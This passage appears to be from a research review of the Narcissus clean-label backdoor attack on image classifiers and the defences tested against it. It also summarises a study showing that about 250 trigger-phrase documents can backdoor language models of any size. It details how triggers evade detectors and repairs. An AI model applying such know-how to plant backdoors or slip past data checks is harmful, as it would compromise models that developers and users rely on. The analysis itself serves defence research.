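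The results table in the Narcissus paper has a "Clean" column with a success rate of 0.44% for CIFAR-10. This is probably the share of ordinary pictures that a clean model mistakes for birds, though neither the paper's caption nor any independent source settles whether it is instead a clean model's response to the Narcissus trigger. The same 0.44% appears in a second table that compares different triggers, where a trigger-specific result would normally differ from one trigger to the next. The size also fits, because the accuracy figures imply that the clean model misclassifies about 4.2% of pictures that are not birds. If those errors were spread evenly over the nine wrong answers, about 0.47% of the pictures would be labelled "bird".

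Other experiments give indirect evidence that the attack's success comes mostly from the poisoned training images. With easy pictures, Nguyen and colleagues' attack had success rates of only 13.06% on CIFAR-10 and 1.88% on Tiny-ImageNet. Those models had still trained on poisoned images, so the pattern would probably have done no better on a model trained without them. With the limit of 8, average success fell from 43.95% to 1.39% when Bhat and colleagues used one of their methods to remove the pattern from the training images. The cleaning could also have made the model less sensitive to faint patterns in general, so this is not quite a test of an ordinary clean model.

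### Counts and percentages in language models

An attack that works with 25 poisoned images among 50,000 may depend on the number of poisoned images or on their percentage of the dataset. If the percentage matters, a developer can dilute the poison by collecting more clean data. But a larger dataset offers little protection if the number matters, and it gives an attacker more places to insert the same few images.

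Souly, Rando and colleagues tested this on language models in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025). The researchers came mainly from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute. They trained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch and gave the larger models proportionally more text, as developers usually do. Each poisoned document contained ordinary text, then a trigger phrase, then random gibberish. The backdoor worked if the trained model produced gibberish after the trigger and normal text otherwise.

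The attack worked at every model size with 250 poisoned documents, even though the largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. It did not work with 100 documents. The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training text for the 600-million-parameter model and 0.00016% for the 13-billion-parameter model. Earlier research had assumed that the attacker controlled a fixed share of the training text, such as 0.1%, which would be about 600 times as much for the largest model.

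Souly and colleagues found much the same with other kinds of backdoor. They continued training an existing model so that a trigger would make it switch from English to German. Poison rates ranged from 0.1% to 5%, but success depended mainly on how many poisoned examples the model was trained on. They also poisoned fine-tuning, the later stage in which developers teach a model to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. In these experiments, increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference to how many poisoned examples the attack needed.

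One possible reason is that larger models learn more from each example, which may offset the dilution. But further training on clean text gradually weakened the language-switching backdoor, and Souly and colleagues did not test whether backdoors from pretraining survive realistic safety training.

Their attacker also has much more freedom than the one in Narcissus, who can only make faint changes to pictures that keep their correct labels. The language-model attacker can write any text, including gibberish that a human reader would spot immediately. In that respect, the attack is closer to a dirty-label attack.

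The Narcissus results do not establish that the number of poisoned images needed stays nearly constant as the dataset grows. The three datasets differ in content, picture size and number of classes, and Zeng and colleagues used a different number of poisoned images for each. A comparable test would keep the same 25 poisoned bird images and train on increasingly large sets of clean images. It would also need to add clean birds and other clean images separately, because the poisoned share of the target class may matter more than the poisoned share of the whole dataset.

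## Which defences stop Narcissus?

Collecting more clean data may not dilute an attack like Narcissus, so developers need another defence. Zeng and colleagues tested five in the Narcissus paper, and only the frequency detector from their own earlier work stopped the original attack. Other researchers have since had more success by cleaning the pictures before training.

### Four defences that failed

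Three of the defences try to repair an already trained model. Zeng and colleagues tested each one on a CIFAR-10 model trained with 25 poisoned bird pictures. Before repair, the model had a clean accuracy of 95.34% and an attack success rate of 97.10%.

Neural Cleanse assumes that the trigger is small and sits in one place. For each class, it searches for a small pattern that makes the model assign other pictures to that class. If the trigger is a patch, the target class needs a much smaller pattern than the rest, and this outlier reveals the backdoor. The Narcissus trigger covers the whole picture, and the patterns Neural Cleanse produced for the other classes did too, so it flagged none of them as an outlier.

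Fine-pruning removes neurons that stay inactive on clean pictures, then trains the model a little more on clean data. It relies on the backdoor having its own neurons, as the one in the BadNets traffic-sign classifier did. Across four settings, fine-pruning lowered Narcissus's success rate only to between 90.8% and 96.5%. Zeng and colleagues suggest that the Narcissus pattern activates many of the same neurons as real birds, which pruning has to leave in place.

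I-BAU, an earlier method from Jia's group, makes no assumption about the trigger's size. It alternates between finding a pattern that misleads the model and training the model to ignore that pattern. One round removed most of the backdoors in its original tests. Its results against Narcissus were erratic, and the attack kept some of its effect even after 100 rounds.

Anti-Backdoor Learning works during training, on the assumption that a model learns poisoned pictures faster than clean ones. It sets aside the 1% of pictures with the lowest loss early on, then trains the model to unlearn them. Zeng and colleagues found that Narcissus still succeeded 98.47% of the time with 25 poisoned pictures. The 500 pictures set aside included only three birds and none of the poisoned pictures.

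With 250 poisoned images, it caught three, about as many as 500 randomly chosen pictures would include. This is surprising, since the pattern should make the poisoned birds easier to classify. One possible reason is that birds are fairly hard to classify. The undefended model classified 93.44% of them correctly, compared with 95.34% of all pictures, so the lowest losses may mostly belong to other classes.

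### What the frequency detector caught

The frequency detector caught every image with the original Narcissus trigger. Its overall accuracy was 98.34%, which implies that it also flagged about 3.3% of clean images. The attack limits how much each pixel can change but not how sharply neighbouring pixels can differ, and Zeng and colleagues acknowledge that the trigger has many high-frequency artifacts.

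A low-frequency version of the trigger reduced the detection rate to 58.96%, but it needed 400 poisoned images instead of 25 to reach its reported success rate of 90.30%. That is a poison ratio of 0.8%, or 8% of the bird class. It also reduced clean accuracy to 93.16%, from 95.59% for a model trained without poison, while the original attack had reduced it by only 0.4 points.

The paper therefore shows that Narcissus can work with 25 images and can often evade the detector, but not that it can do both at once. The evasion is also incomplete. If the detector caught the same share of the 400 poisoned training images, about 164 would remain after a developer discarded the flagged ones. Zeng and colleagues do not test whether those would be enough for the attack to work.

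### Cleaning the pictures before training

A purifier changes every training picture slightly to destroy any hidden pattern, so the developer doesn't have to know which pictures are poisoned. Bhat and colleagues designed two for PureGen, which appeared at NeurIPS in 2024. One uses an energy-based model, a network that gives natural-looking pictures a low score, called energy, and unusual ones a high score. It moves each picture x towards lower energy in many small steps:

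new x = x − s∇E(x) + √(2s) ε

Here E(x) is the picture's energy, ∇E(x) is the direction in which energy rises fastest, s sets the step size, and ε is random noise. Poisoned pictures started with higher energy than clean ones. The poisoned pictures were closest to their unpoisoned originals after about 150 steps, and further steps began to damage the content. The other purifier uses a diffusion model, which adds noise to the picture and then removes it with a network trained on natural images.

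Bhat and colleagues compared both purifiers with three simpler defences. The first, EPIC, discards training pictures whose effect on the model's parameters is unlike that of other pictures. The second, JPEG compression, is a baseline. The third, from Liu, Yang and Mirzasoleiman's *Friendly Noise against Adversarial Noise* (2022), is designed to disrupt faint poison patterns. It finds a large change to each picture that barely affects the model's output, then adds that change and fresh random noise during training. Liu and colleagues used it to reduce Sleeper Agent's success from 83.48% to 21.52%. The Narcissus result comes from Bhat and colleagues.

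*PureVQ-GAN* (Branch, Pooladzandi and colleagues, 2025) introduced a newer purifier that compresses a picture into an 8-by-8 grid of number lists. It replaces each list with the nearest of 512 standard ones and rebuilds the picture from them. The standard lists can describe ordinary image content but capture little of a faint added pattern. A second network, trained to tell real pictures from rebuilt ones, keeps the results sharp.

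The table shows results for CIFAR-10 with 500 poisoned images and a limit of 8 on changes to pixel values. Success rates are averages over the ten possible target classes, and "worst class" is the highest rate for any one of them.

| Defence | Attack success | Worst class | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 43.95% | 93.59% | 94.89% |
| EPIC | 27.31% | 84.71% | 82.20% |
| Friendly Noise | 8.32% | 83.03% | 91.01% |
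| JPEG compression | 1.78% | 4.13% | 92.94% |
| PureGen, diffusion | 1.64% | 2.83% | 90.99% |
| PureGen, energy-based | 1.39% | 2.50% | 92.92% |
| PureVQ-GAN | 1.64% | not given | 94.61% |

The last four defences almost eliminate the backdoor. A model with 93% clean accuracy and no backdoor would misclassify about 0.8% of pictures into a given wrong class, so differences among attack success rates between 1.39% and 1.78% mean little. JPEG compression and the PureGen purifiers also kept attack success between 1.4% and 2.3% on three other network designs.

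Friendly Noise performs well on average but fails badly for at least one class. Liu and colleagues say the method works because many poisons must have a precise effect on training, which a small disturbance ruins. Narcissus may be less fragile because it uses the same pattern on every picture. The shared pattern could also explain EPIC's weak result, since a pattern that strengthens the usual evidence for a class may not make a picture's effect on training unusual.

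PureVQ-GAN has higher clean accuracy than PureGen, but the comparison is not quite fair. Branch and colleagues trained their purifier on the same poisoned CIFAR-10 pictures that they then cleaned, while PureGen's main CIFAR-10 results come from purifiers trained on ImageNet pictures. Their figures for the other defences match the PureGen paper's to the second decimal, and the two papers share several authors, so the later paper does not independently confirm the earlier results. PureVQ-GAN has a clearer advantage in speed. It runs over 50 times faster because it needs one pass through a network instead of many steps per picture.

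### Why does JPEG compression work?

JPEG compression stores an image's fine waves less precisely than its broad ones and discards many of them. The detector's result indicates that the original Narcissus pattern has strong high frequencies, so compression can remove much of it while leaving a recognisable bird. Branch and colleagues point out that compression also removes some detail that a classifier could use, which fits the two-point drop in clean accuracy.

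If this explanation is right, a low-frequency trigger should survive compression better. The purification results in the table are for the original kind of Narcissus trigger, so they do not test this prediction.

Compression was also much less reliable on CINIC-10, a larger dataset with the same ten classes. Bhat and colleagues report an average attack success rate of 18.89% after compression. For the worst class it was 92.12%, about the same as with no defence (90.79%). PureGen's diffusion version reduced the worst-class rate to 7.74%, and its energy-based version reduced it to 29.48%.

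PureGen also has limits. With 500 poisoned images and pixel changes of up to 16, as in the original attack, it reduced the attack's average success rate from 83.63% to 5.21% with diffusion and 7.35% with the energy-based model, but clean accuracy dropped from about 94% to 86%. When Bhat and colleagues poisoned all 5,000 images in the target class with the same limit on pixel changes, the attack still succeeded 53.79% of the time against their best combination of the two methods. However, an attacker who controls an entire class is far more powerful than the contributor in the Narcissus scenario.

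### Finding the backdoor in a finished model

A developer who downloads a trained model has no training pictures to clean. The usual approach is to test each class for signs that a backdoor targets it, then remove any backdoor found.

Arazzi and Nocera (2026), in *LoRA as Oracle*, do this with an adapter, a small set of extra parameters that changes a model while the original parameters W stay fixed. They train one adapter for each class and measure the change ΔW that it makes. If the model has already learned a shortcut to a class, training it further towards that class should need only a small change in a direction that W already supports. Their suspicion score for class c is

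P(c) = z(alignment of ΔW with W) − z(‖ΔW‖ / ‖W‖)

where ‖·‖ measures size, and z expresses how far a class lies from the typical class. On three attacks with wrong labels and a 20% poison ratio, the class with the highest score was the true target 86.7% of the time.

Arazzi and Nocera found that neither this method nor any other they tested could identify the target class of a Narcissus attack. They attribute the failure to the attack's correct labels, which leave the target class without an unusual signature in the model's parameters.

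Removal worked much better when they knew the class. Their method reconstructs a pattern that makes the model classify clean pictures as the suspected class, then trains an adapter to classify pictures with that pattern correctly. When they did not know the class, they shortlisted two to four, tried removal for each, and kept the change that stopped the attack. The table gives attack success on CIFAR-10, with clean accuracy in brackets.

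| Network | Before repair | Repair with class known | Repair from shortlist |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | about 100% (76.3%) | 0.5% (72.3%) | 1.6% (71.9%) |
| VGG-19 | about 100% (87.4%) | 0.2% (82.5%) | 76.2% (84.3%) |
| DenseNet | about 100% (89.6%) | 8.7% (87.7%) | 0.1% (87.1%) |
| Vision transformer | about 100% (52.0%) | 0.0% (38.0%) | 0.0% (38.0%) |

The defence failed on VGG-19 because its shortlist did not include the bird class. Removing a suspected backdoor from all ten classes is a poor substitute. On VGG-19, this lowered clean accuracy by 13.4 points, and the attack still succeeded every time.

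The shortlist results may be too optimistic. Finding out which change stops the attack requires measuring the attack's success, which normally requires the trigger. But in Arazzi and Nocera's scenario, the auditor does not know the trigger and has no triggered pictures.

Another approach is to ignore the class's normal features during the search. Yang, Miller and Kesidis (2025), in *Improving the Sensitivity of Backdoor Detectors via Class Subspace Orthogonalization*, build on detectors that search for an input the model assigns to one class with extreme confidence. A class with very distinctive features can produce such an input without any backdoor. They therefore penalise inputs that resemble the class's clean pictures, so whatever still produces high confidence is more likely to be a trigger. For the Label-Consistent attack on CIFAR-10, this raised one detector's accuracy from 30% to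 76%.

Narcissus should be a difficult case for this approach because the attacker designs the pattern to look like the target class to a neural network. Yang and colleagues tested a similar idea, with pieces of a dog's face as the trigger and "dog" as the target class. Their detector identified at least 90% of the backdoored models, even when the pieces were nearly opaque. But that attack used wrong labels, which probably left a clearer trace than Narcissus does.

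### Does removing the trigger also remove real features?

Zeng and colleagues argue that the repairs failed because the Narcissus trigger contains features as persistent as the real features of the class, so any attempt to remove it "would inevitably hurt the model accuracy". Their evidence comes mainly from I-BAU. As I-BAU ran, the patterns it found began to resemble recognisable objects before it had fully removed the backdoor. The version that produced the clearest objects also reduced clean accuracy the most.

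I-BAU often damages models that have never had a Narcissus trigger, though. In Arazzi and Nocera's tests on attacks with wrong labels, it left models with an average clean accuracy of 54.6%, compared with 78.2% for their own method. I-BAU and another repair method also lowered the accuracy of CIFAR-10 models that had no backdoor by 20 to 31 percentage points on average. The accuracy loss that Zeng and colleagues observed may therefore come partly from the repair method.

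The fine-pruning results also do not settle whether birds and the trigger share features. Clean accuracy stayed at 94% or more while the attack kept working. Stronger retraining reduced the model to random guessing, which is little evidence either way.

The adapter repairs are the best evidence against the word "inevitably". When the target class was known, they nearly eliminated the attack on three convolutional networks and lowered clean accuracy by only 1.9 to 4.9 points. Older methods could also suppress the attack, but Arazzi and Nocera report that those methods lowered accuracy by 18 to 76 points. This pattern fits a trigger that overlaps with real features but can still be separated from them by a sufficiently narrow change. The evidence is weaker for the vision transformer, which lost 14 points. The convolutional networks were also less accurate before repair than the 95% model in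 the original paper, so the same repair might lower a better model's accuracy by more or less.

Purification removes the pattern before the model can learn it, so it does not test the claim directly. But it shows that a developer with access to the training data can often avoid the problem.

### Narcissus as a test for new defences

Researchers now use Narcissus as a hard test case for several kinds of defence. Branch and colleagues describe it as harder than the other attacks in their comparison, and Yang and colleagues include it among 13 attacks. Arazzi and Nocera chose it as the most difficult case for methods that inspect a model's parameters. They call its trigger low-frequency, but that description does not fit the original version, which the frequency detector caught.

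The tests are hard to compare because they start from attacks of different strength. Before any defence was applied, the attack's success rate was 97.10% in Zeng and colleagues' defence experiments, but only 56.16% when Nguyen and colleagues repeated it with 25 images and 43.95% in the main purification tests. A final success rate of 2% is therefore a larger reduction in some experiments than in others.

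The purification tests used 500 poisoned images, 20 times as many as the original attack. A purifier treats each image separately, so it should do at least as well against 25 faint patterns of the same kind. Methods that look for poisoned images as a group, or for their effect on a finished model, may do worse with so few. Yang and colleagues found that such methods did worse against other attacks at the lowest poison ratios that still worked. One detector had originally identified 95% of BadNets backdoors at a 5% poison ratio, but it identified only 54% at 0.1%.
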